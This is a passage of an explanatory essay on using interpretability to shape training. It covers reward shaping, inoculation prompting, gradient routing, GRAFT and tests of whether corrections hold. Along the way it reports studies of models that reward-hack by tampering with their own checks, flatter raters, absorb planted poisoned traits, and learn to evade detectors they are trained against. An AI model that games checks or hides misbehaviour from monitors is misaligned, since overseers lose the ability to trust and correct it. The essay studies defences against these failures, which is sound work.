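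Stopping early may also leave some misalignment that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its copy trained on secure code.

### Not fighting gradient descent

Goodfire's more ambitious programme, *intentional design*, aims to use interpretability tools to decide what a model learns from each training example. Its central principle is that developers should change the training process so that learning an unwanted concept no longer reduces the loss. If learning the concept would still reduce the loss, blocking it will eventually fail, as projecting out the pirate features did.

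In the calculation with two features, changing the target from 1 to 0 would do this. Neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ would receive a gradient, so there would be nothing to reroute, however long training lasted. The difficulty is changing the target for one unwanted behaviour while leaving the rest of the data intact.

Goodfire says that its algorithms can select some lessons from an example and reject others, and that training has not got around them in its experiments so far. These are a company's claims about its own methods, and the essay doesn't specify the algorithms or report measurements for them. Goodfire acknowledges that current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours and that the meaning of a model's components may change during training. BLOCK-EM's failure in longer runs supports the warning about constraints, but it doesn't show that Goodfire's alternatives work.

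### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the principle a more precise form. They consider training that rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The model that balances the two best is

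$$\pi_*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its original probabilities.

Suppose a model is equally likely at first to give either of two answers to a question, one flattering and one plain. Raters of the training answers tended to prefer flattery, so the flattering answer earns one extra unit of reward. With $\beta=1$, training changes the odds of flattery to $e$ to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and the model flatters 73% of the time. If developers subtract the extra unit from the reward, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the model flatters 50% of the time.

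Bhalla and colleagues call this *explaining away* a concept. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from concepts such as helpfulness, safety and flattery, the exponential turns the sum into a product, and subtracting one contribution removes one factor. *Reward shaping* does so directly, using a score $s_u(x,y)$ for how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept $u$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

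The score can come from an SAE feature, a concept direction, or a *probe* (a small classifier that reads a model's activations). Unlike BLOCK-EM's penalty, this correction applies to the answer itself, so it should work regardless of which internal features produced the flattery, as long as the score still detects it.

The correction has to be the right strength. In the example, subtracting half a unit leaves flattery at 62%, and subtracting two units lowers it to 27%, below the model's original level. The contributions also have to be separate. If the flattery score partly responds to friendliness, the correction will penalise friendly answers that flatter nobody.

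Inoculation prompting changes the model's starting point instead of the reward. Suppose 73% of the answers in a supervised training set are flattering. A model that flatters half the time must change to match them. If developers add an instruction to flatter to the training prompts, and this raises the model's rate to 73%, the model already matches the data and has nothing to learn about flattery. When they remove the instruction after training, the rate returns to 50%.

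With a reward, the outcome depends on which model the penalty uses for comparison. If that model also receives the instruction, its odds of flattery are already $e$ to 1. The reward multiplies those odds, so the optimum under the instruction is 88% flattery, and training still pushes the model to become more flattering. If the penalty uses the original model without the instruction, the optimum is 73%. The instruction alone already produces that rate, so the cancellation works.

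Preventative steering changes the starting point in the same way. *Data filtering*, the last of the four methods Bhalla and colleagues discuss, removes or downweights the examples or individual tokens in which the concept explains why people preferred an answer.

### Testing the four methods

Bhalla and colleagues tested the four methods by planting unwanted traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of prompts in the supervised training data to show the trait. In the preference data, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, they gave 5% of prompts a new pair in which only the preferred answer showed it.

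This small amount of poisoned data was enough to teach all five traits. On one set of test prompts, half of the answers mentioned goblins. The methods generally made the traits much less common when applied during preference training. Filtering individual tokens was the least reliable for broad traits such as formality, which are spread across a whole answer.

The experiment tests whether developers can remove a trait once they know about it. Bhalla and colleagues planted the traits themselves and built each concept direction from separate examples of the same trait, which is easier than correcting a fault that nobody has described.

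They also looked at unwanted formatting, including bold text, emoji, tables and dashes, which the models had picked up from Dolci, a public preference dataset that had not been poisoned. This time token filtering and reward shaping most consistently returned the rates of this formatting to their levels before preference training, and accuracy on standard tests mostly held up. Token filtering probably did better here because an emoji or a dash occupies a definite place in the text. Results also varied considerably with the classifier used to detect the formatting.

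To decide which concepts to explain away, developers need to know what a model will learn from a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE features in the preferred and rejected answers, and used the differences to predict which groups of features would become more common after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The researchers also used them to find examples in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model was less safe after training on the dataset. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58% of the variation, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

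### Choosing data to produce a structure

*Patterning* also changes what the data teach, but it starts from the internal structure that developers want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measure how a small change in the training data affects different parts of a network. If $dh$ lists changes in the amounts of different kinds of data and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in measures of internal structure, then for small changes

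$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

The entries of the matrix $\chi$ are *susceptibilities*. Its pseudoinverse, $\chi^\dagger$, gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired change in structure, if any does. Suppose adding a unit of data A raises the first measure of structure by 2 and the second by 1, while adding a unit of data B raises both by 1. To raise only the first measure by 1, developers can add one unit of A and remove one unit of B, which changes the first by $2-1=1$ and the second by $1-1=0$.

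Wang and Murfet tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters. By giving more or less weight to certain tokens, they could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of its *induction circuit*, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

Their second experiment is closer to the problem of spurious features. Small networks learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets is balanced, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Training tends to favour the rule that tolerates more variation in the weights. Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to make the unwanted rule less tolerant of that variation, which changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

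The evidence so far comes from very small models, and estimating the susceptibilities involves repeatedly sampling weights near a trained solution. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Wang and Murfet hypothesise that ordinary training resembles it. Patterning is therefore far from a practical remedy for emergent misalignment, but it might eventually help developers choose training examples before a fault appears.

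### Training against interpretability tools

BLOCK-EM, reward shaping with probes and intentional design all use interpretability tools to influence training. The same tools could help people check a finished model for dangerous behaviour. Many safety researchers fear that using them in training will make them useless for checking, because models can learn to evade a detector they are trained against.

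Steven Byrnes calls the practice "interpretability-in-the-loop training" in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, and agrees that it deserves its bad reputation. He quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025.

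The longer BLOCK-EM runs are an example of this danger. The 20 features were good indicators of misalignment before Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised them, but afterwards their activations stayed low in a model that gave misaligned answers about a third of the time. A new search still found informative features, so the tool itself had not failed. Choosing which parts of a gradient to apply could have the same weakness, because nobody can reject a part they have not identified or have labelled wrongly.

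Goodfire accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way, but argues that fairly straightforward changes can prevent it. Its main evidence is a hallucination experiment by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to review factual claims in its own answers and to maintain, retract or correct each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled examples of good and bad revisions. They then trained probes to predict these labels and used the probes to supply the reward during reinforcement learning, at about a ninetieth of the cost per revision.

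The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. Training the new model doesn't change the copy's activations for a given text, so training can increase the reward only by changing what the new model writes. The probes can still score that text incorrectly, as can any learned reward.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model hallucinating less to begin with. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The total also depended on generating 32 possible revisions and using the probes to select the best. The untrained model already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted.

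Goodfire also reports that the reward held up over billions of tokens of training and that the probe still detected hallucinations when run on the new model's own activations. Both results bear on the dispute because they suggest that the detector still worked after training. However, they cover only one behaviour in a 12-billion-parameter model and come from the company that developed the method. *Anatomy of Post-Training* is not independent support either, since it shares five authors with *Features as Rewards*.

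*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides more independent evidence. It fitted a probe before reinforcement learning to estimate whether a problem's answer was derivable, then applied the same probe to the trained models. In ten runs where the model's behaviour had collapsed, the probe still scored a derivable problem above an underivable one 92 to 99% of the time. But the average scores for underivable problems had risen above the original cutoff of zero, so the probe would have labelled many of them as derivable. A frozen probe may therefore need a new cutoff even if it still ranks cases well. The reward did not appear to include this probe, so the result shows that a probe can keep ranking problems well after ordinary training, but not that it would do so if the model were trained against it.

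Byrnes's defence is about what might be possible in principle. A person can feel pleasure or distress at the thought that a distant friend is happy or suffering. Byrnes infers from this that the brain's reward system can respond to beliefs inside a learned model of the world, yet he observes that compassion does not usually fade with age. Something similar might be valuable in an AI system, though he thinks a theory is needed to tell the safe arrangements from the harmful ones. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the human arrangement may be robust because an accurate sense of what others feel is useful for so much else. Researchers have not built probes with this property, so the analogy gives little reassurance about current methods.

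Some critics oppose even research on the subject, because they expect AI companies to adopt the results and so damage their own safety checks. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that adoption would require painful changes to highly optimised training systems. This is plausible for methods that alter the backward pass, but perhaps less so for a frozen probe, which could replace an ordinary reward model.

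A possible compromise is to use different tools for training and testing, much as researchers keep test data separate from training data. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training, and slower, more thorough ones before release, including models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The company describes this as hypothetical and says it needs extensive testing. It also acknowledges that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a change that makes the training tools fail could make the testing tools fail too.

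## Confining unwanted learning to a removable part of the network

Penalties, projection and BLOCK-EM are all meant to keep a network from using an unwanted concept. *Gradient routing* lets the network learn the concept, but only in a region that developers delete after training. Because this region can still fit the training data, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the concept, which should make rerouting less likely.

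### Masking the gradient

The procedure in *Gradient Routing* has four steps:

1. Label some of the examples that teach the unwanted concept.
2. Choose a region of the network to hold it, often by adding new units.
3. Train on all the data, but mask the gradients of the labelled examples so that, in the chosen layers, they update only that region.
4. Delete the region, and fine-tune briefly on other data if the deletion has damaged the network.

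The mask uses a *stop-gradient* operation, written $\operatorname{stop}(a)$ here, which returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. If $m$ is a mask with one entry for each activation, the layer passes on

$$a' = m\odot a + (1-m)\odot\operatorname{stop}(a)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The value of $a'$ always equals $a$, so the network's output does not change. In the backward pass, the derivative reaches $a$ only where $m$ is 1.

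Suppose two weights each produce one activation, and the second weight belongs to the removable region. For a labelled example, the ordinary gradient is (0.4, 0.6). The mask (0, 1) changes it to (0, 0.6), so a step of size 0.1 lowers the second weight by 0.06 and leaves the first unchanged. For unlabelled examples, the mask is (1, 1) and both weights are updated. Masks can also contain fractions, or negative numbers that move weights outside the removable region in the opposite direction from the ordinary update.

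Masking the gradient at an activation differs slightly from masking the gradient of a weight. The weights that later layers apply to the masked activation still receive gradients, so some of the unwanted learning can end up in those weights. Earlier layers lose the part of their gradient that would have passed through the masked activation.

### Absorption

Routing is more useful when developers can label only some of the unwanted examples, because if they could label them all, they could leave them out of training. *Absorption* is the claim that what the network learns from unlabelled examples of the same kind also ends up mostly in the chosen region. According to *Gradient Routing*, training on the labelled examples first creates useful features there. Those features then help the network predict the unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to drive learning of the same features elsewhere.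 This resembles gradient starvation, except that here the failure to learn the other features is intended.

A small calculation shows why this could help. Suppose the output is the sum of a protected weight and a removable one, both starting at zero, and every unwanted example has a target of 1. If half of these examples are labelled, the removable weight is trained on all of them and the protected weight only on the unlabelled half. With small training steps, the removable weight ends at 2/3 and the protected weight at 1/3, so deleting the removable weight leaves a third of the behaviour. Filtering out the labelled examples instead would leave all of it, because the unlabelled examples are enough to teach the behaviour.

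Without any labels, the two weights would each end at 1/2, and deleting the region would still remove half the behaviour. An experiment therefore needs a control in which researchers delete the same region after training without routing.

### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Routing sent the handwritten digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. The researchers then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. Its average pixel error was 0.08 on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same image each time. The split also required a penalty on the size of the code's entries. When an autoencoder was trained only on 5–9, without routing or a penalty, a decoder could reconstruct 0–4 from its code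 equally well, so withholding examples evidently does not guarantee that a network lacks the features to handle them.

Routing the updates for one concept to part of a network can also draw related concepts there. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers confined the updates for predicting the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed the updates for those words.

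Researchers tested *unlearning*, the removal of a capability from a model, using children's stories and a 28-million-parameter model. The stories to forget, a fifth of the total, mentioned trees, forests or woodland. Routing sent the words typical of these stories to 64 new units in each of five layers. When some of the stories to forget lacked labels, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 of them. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

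The same test gives indirect evidence for absorption. An alternative method, DEMix, trained one module on the labelled stories and a separate module on everything else. It removed nothing unless every label was present. The labelled module was not used to predict the unlabelled stories, so it could not absorb anything from them.

The researchers also routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region initially raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). After brief fine-tuning on ordinary text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

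In the reinforcement learning experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid earned reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost, but the researchers wanted it to seek only diamonds. For only some episodes, they knew which square the agent had reached, and they routed those episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module. With labels for 5% of squares, the diamond module alone performed about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels. This solution depends on the agent still behaving sensibly without the ghost module, and not every network would.

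### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, adapted routing to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, came out of a collaboration between Anthropic and several other institutions. It reserves some units and attention heads (the parts that move information between words) for the unwanted subject, and treats three kinds of text differently:

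| Text | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as acceptable | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The acceptable texts give the network practice at working without the reserved weights. The method also masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients, which stops later layers from learning the unwanted subject and leaves the other gradients intact. This made a large difference when Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2024 version finished training with losses similar to those a simple filtering run reached a fifth of the way through.

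To measure absorption, researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part of the network meant to hold Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell as models got larger, which is encouraging, but the models covered only a small range of sizes.

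Shilov and colleagues also found that, in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, even without masking. In the other weights, Spanish gradients were only slightly smaller than English ones. Gradient size alone therefore does not explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the direction of the updates may matter as well.

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units per layer reserved for biology. Shilov and colleagues compared it with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A higher percentage means the model is worse at that subject, which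 is the goal for biology but undesirable for other subjects.

| Method | Biology (%) | Related sciences (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they were trained on additional general articles with the compute that filtering saved. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that made general knowledge worse.

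A model that performs poorly on biology may still have the knowledge but suppress it. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of half biology and half other text, and counted the steps until it matched an ordinary model on biology. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, took 50 steps. The model trained with the weak filter took 325 steps, and the models trained with the strict filter and with masking each took 350.

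Some of this resistance could reflect the masked model's slightly poorer general knowledge. Compared with less trained versions of the filtered models that matched its general knowledge, the masked model resisted for about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so part of the removal was probably shallow. These results are still far better than RMU's, but they come from small models and use loss as a proxy for capability. Deletion also doesn't stop a model from using biological information that a user puts in the prompt.

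Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They used a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so that one training run could supply models with different abilities to different users. With complete labels, the results closely matched those of models trained separately on filtered data. However, a simpler method did equally well. It trains a model on the general data, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter for each subject.

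Routing gained a clear advantage when half the data had no labels. After deletion, the model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering or adapters, the equivalent figure was 85%. General language ability helps a model predict specialised text, so the 60% figure does not mean that the model kept most of its virology knowledge. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

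### GRAFT

The removable part can also hold an unwanted behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model and adds two small adapters, RETAIN and FORGET, to every layer. A monitor flags some of the reward-hacking answers. Flagged answers update only the FORGET adapter, with a doubled gradient, and all other answers update both. The reward stays the same during training, and the researchers delete the FORGET adapter afterwards.

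The doubling makes up for updating one adapter instead of two. Without it, flagged cheating would have less influence on training, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty. GRAFT also includes *anchor* exercises with only the RETAIN adapter switched on, so that the model learns to perform without the other adapter.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns both a solution and the code that checks it, so it could earn the reward by tampering with the check or changing the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles and solved 60.2% in a version where cheating was impossible. After GRAFT, it cheated on 1.6% and solved 79.2%.

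The model cheated more with the alternatives to GRAFT. With no intervention, it cheated on most puzzles. Penalising flagged answers still left a cheating rate of about 26%, because the monitor detected only one of the three kinds of cheating. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model solved as many puzzles as with GRAFT but cheated on about 22%, so the routing mattered as well as the deletion. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

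This experiment provides little evidence about absorption, because there was little unlabelled cheating to absorb. Before deletion, the model had settled on the kind of cheating that the monitor flagged, and other kinds hardly appeared. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already earns the reward one way gains less from discovering another. In smaller tests where unflagged cheating persisted throughout training, they did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak.

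Those tests used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions about everyday objects and earned extra reward for padding some answers with words such as "actually". Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with any other method, but often learned the task less well than those trained with the penalty. GRAFT's anchor exercises here also penalised flagged answers, so the reduction in cheating was not due only to routing. When Ward and colleagues changed which words the monitor recognised in an addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every kind of prompt before deletion and so never practised sorting.

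Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the recordings showed cheating, and only a fifth of those carried a label. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that explicitly told it to cheat:

| Model | Tasks on which it cheated when told to |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 30% |
| Trained only on honest solutions | about 30% |
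| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 80% |
| GRAFT | none |

GRAFT also produced correct solutions as often as the model trained only on honest examples. But deletion alone cannot explain its cheating rate of zero, because removing both adapters would restore the original model, which cheated on about 30% of tasks. The RETAIN adapter must have learned to counteract cheating, perhaps because it was trained alongside a FORGET adapter that strongly promoted cheating. This may be welcome, but it is different from confining a behaviour and removing it. The result also comes from a single training run. Without the special prompt, most methods, including the one without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks.

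### Costs

Routing needs fewer labels than filtering, but the labelled examples have to represent the rest of the unwanted data well enough for the network to use the same features for both. This is easiest when labels are missing at random, as in the Spanish experiment. Routing can fail when the labelled and unlabelled cases differ systematically, as it did in the addition task. Selective gradient masking also needs a set of examples that are confidently labelled as acceptable, and GRAFT may need exercises that do not allow cheating. Without these anchor exercises, SmolLM2's performance fell to almost nothing in two of the six environments.

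Deleting the region usually removes some useful ability too. In GRAFT, for example, unflagged answers update both adapters, so the deleted adapter may contain part of what the model learned about the intended task. The region's design affects how much is lost, and there is no general rule for choosing a design. Ward and colleagues found that adding separate units confined cheating better than using two LoRA adapters, which modify the same weight matrix and tend to learn the same things from unflagged examples.

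Strict masking also weakens the full model, which matters to anyone who wants to keep it for trusted users. Before deletion, the standard Wikipedia model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Looser masking reduced that gap to 30%, but deletion then removed somewhat less of the model's biology knowledge.

Entanglement is harder to overcome. Medicine depends on biology, so there may be no way to remove one without harming the other. In principle, routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but the 38% penalty on related sciences shows that the separation is far from complete.

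### Routing compared with penalties and projection

Routing is most attractive when developers can recognise examples of a problem but have no reliable concept direction for it. Projection and penalties such as RR-ClArC both depend on that direction, and a wrong one can leave the fault in place. Routing depends on labels, and training determines how the region represents the concept. Routing also suits behaviour that occurs in only some examples, such as cheating, and cases where developers may want to switch an ability back on.

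A collar is a less natural target for routing, because a photograph in CelebA that shows a collar usually shows hair as well, and a mask that depends only on the photograph would send what the network learns about both to the removable region. The result would resemble filtering out the photographs with collars, but with more tolerance for collars that the labels missed. That might work, since the network can still learn hair colour from most photographs without collars, but it is untested, as the routing experiments so far deal with subjects, languages and cheating. If the spurious feature appeared in nearly every photograph, the rest of the network would have too little left to learn from. A penalty along the collar direction can act on the collar without affecting the hair, and it can correct an already trained network.

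## Testing a correction before release

One good measurement is not enough to show that a correction worked. BLOCK-EM, for example, kept its chosen features inactive while the misalignment returned. Developers can run the fastest tests first, so that they can rule out a bad correction before spending time on the slower ones.

### Accuracy by group

The simplest test compares accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images that contain the spurious feature. Developers can build the second set by adding the feature to every clean image, as Dreyer and colleagues did with timestamps and extra brightness. If they cannot insert the feature convincingly, they can select images that already have it, as with collars. Insertion is better because the two sets then differ only in that feature, and developers can count how many predictions it flips.

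A test set can hide the fault even if every image in it contains the feature. If 90% of the photographs with collars show dark hair, a network that predicts "not blonde" whenever it detects a collar is 90% accurate on them. Its accuracy on blonde people with collars is zero, so the next test measures worst-group accuracy.

Some researchers prefer *average group accuracy*, the plain mean of the groups' accuracies, because it depends less on one small group. It can rise while the worst group does worse. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retrained the last layer of a hair-colour classifier and saw average group accuracy rise from 72.7% to 73.1% while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. But the rare group had 165 test images, so if it was the worst group both times, the fall amounts to four photographs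 and could easily be chance. With $n$ test images and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points for a group of 165 images and 35 points for a group of two. Developers should therefore count the images in the smallest group before they compare methods.

### Remaining sensitivity

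Accuracy can improve without the network becoming insensitive to the feature, for instance if it has only become better at recognising hair. The TCAV score, which Gupta and colleagues reported for faces, measures the sensitivity that remains. If $X_b$ is the set of images that contain the feature, and $s(x)$ is the output gradient at the chosen layer, the score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x\in X_b : s(x)\cdot h > 0\}\big|}{|X_b|}$$

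A score near 1 means that the concept almost always raises the output, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. At 0.5 it raises the output as often as not, so it has no consistent effect. That is weaker than having no effect, because the score ignores the size of the sensitivity:

| Network | Sensitivity on four images | TCAV score | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
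| B | −5, 5, −4, 6 | 0.5 | 5 |

The score alone makes network B look corrected and network A look badly biased, although the concept barely affects A. If the layers above the chosen one are linear, the sensitivity is the same for every image, so the score is 0 or 1 unless the sensitivity is exactly zero. This may be why Dreyer and colleagues' uncorrected ResNet-18, which has little after its last convolutional layer, scored 1.00 on three of four datasets. VGG-16, which has several more layers after that point, scored between 0.63 and 0.86 on the same three.

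In the same experiments, the score was misleading in both directions. On hair colour, the pixel penalty gave EfficientNet-B0 a perfect score of 0.50, but the model's accuracy was still about 20 points lower on photographs with collars than on those without. On skin lesions, A-ClArC moved ResNet-18's score only from 1.00 to 0.98, although accuracy on biased images rose from 56.8% to 65.0%.

Developers should therefore also report the average size of the sensitivity. This needs a reference scale, because dividing every logit by ten makes the sensitivity ten times smaller without changing any prediction. One option is to divide the sensitivity by the typical gap between the top two logits. After the correction, developers should also estimate the concept direction again from images they didn't use for the first estimate, because a penalty along $h$ will reduce sensitivity along $h$ even if $h$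 misses part of the concept.

### Controls and related concepts

The random control for a projection needs a subspace with the same number of dimensions, and the control for an added vector needs a random vector of the same length. Nadaf added the persona directions to the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, and up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

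A random subspace can be too weak a control, so testing a rival explanation directly is more informative. The persona subspace partly overlaps a known direction for the model's normal assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565, so projecting the subspace out during fine-tuning might have worked by disturbing assistant behaviour in general. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the projection. Broad misalignment was still 0%, which makes that explanation unlikely.

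The next test is for damage to related concepts, and average accuracy is a poor way to find it. If a correction lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average falls by only 0.2 points. To choose which classes to check, Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to images and listed the classes whose logits rose most, such as "digital clock". This finds concepts that share the unwanted direction without guesswork, though it would miss a class whose logit the timestamp lowers. For a language model, the corresponding checks include its refusals and its ability to write a villain when asked.

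### Longer training and relearning

Developers who plan to train for one epoch should also test several, because BLOCK-EM's failure appeared only in longer runs. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second epoch under activation projection, but that result covers only one extra epoch on one model. The test should measure the model's behaviour at each checkpoint as well as the constrained features.

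In a relearning test, developers remove the constraint, fine-tune the corrected model on a little data that teaches the unwanted concept, and count the steps until the concept returns. They compare this count with the number of steps needed by a model that never learned the concept. Shilov and colleagues used such a test on biology knowledge, and the model with scrambled activations regained that knowledge much faster than the others.

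Slow relearning can be misleading, because a model that the correction has damaged in general learns everything slowly. Developers can check for this by also timing how fast the model learns something harmless. The result also holds only for the data and learning rate tested, and another dataset might restore the concept faster.

### Removed or only suppressed

A correction can stop a network from producing a concept without changing the weights that respond to it. Suppose an earlier matrix produces an activation, and the network's output is the inner product of that activation with the readout $(0.5, 1)$. If developers edit the earlier matrix so that it never produces anything along the concept's direction, $u=(1,0)$, the concept disappears from the output. But adding $2u$ to the activation still raises the output by 1, as it did before the edit.

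Nadaf built a *reconstitution test* on this idea. It measures how much steering is needed to bring the unwanted behaviour back in an edited model, and compares that with the amount needed in the unedited model. If the edit removed the behaviour, the edited model should need stronger steering, or steering should have less effect at each strength.

The edit projected up to 12 persona directions out of six matrices in the original model, the two that write to the residual stream at each of three layers:

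$$W \leftarrow (I-UU^\top)\,W$$

Nadaf then steered the model along the leading persona direction at five doses from 0 to 0.30, and measured the margin between misaligned and aligned answers on 75 prompts. The behaviour counted as returning at the first dose where the average margin exceeded its value without steering by more than 4.

| Model | Steering direction | Margin gained per unit of dose | Dose at which it returned |
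|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Never |

The edit did not make the behaviour harder to restore. If anything, the edited model responded 1.21 times as strongly (interval 1.12 to 1.37). The return dose is a coarser measure because the doses were 0.075 apart, so a smaller shift would not show.

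The third row tests whether the edit drove the concept into new directions, in which case steering along the old one would prove nothing. Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, and about 97% of what came out lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. The edit changed the writing matrices in only three of the model's 48 layers, so the others could still write along the same directions. The edited weights had not grown back, because no training took place.

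The result is good evidence that this edit was inadequate, but weaker evidence about more thorough edits. Steering adds the direction after the edited matrices have produced their output, so an edit that changes only that output could hardly raise the dose of steering required. To pass this test, a removal would probably have to change how later layers respond to the direction. The experiment also used a model that had never been misaligned, and it measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging newly generated ones.

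Nadaf tried two other edits, which also failed:

- One removed the direction for being a misaligned assistant, after taking out whatever it shared with depicting a bad character. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 and the margin for depicting such a character by 0.46, so the edit did not target misalignment selectively.
- The other subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. That component was only about 0.3% of each change, and removing it never clearly reduced broad misalignment more than the behaviour the model had been trained to show.

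All three edits apply directions from the activations directly to the rows of the writing matrices, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Nadaf did not edit the weight directions that misaligned fine-tuning changes most. Projecting the persona directions out of a misaligned model's activations while it answered did remove 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%), while projecting out a random subspace had no such effect.

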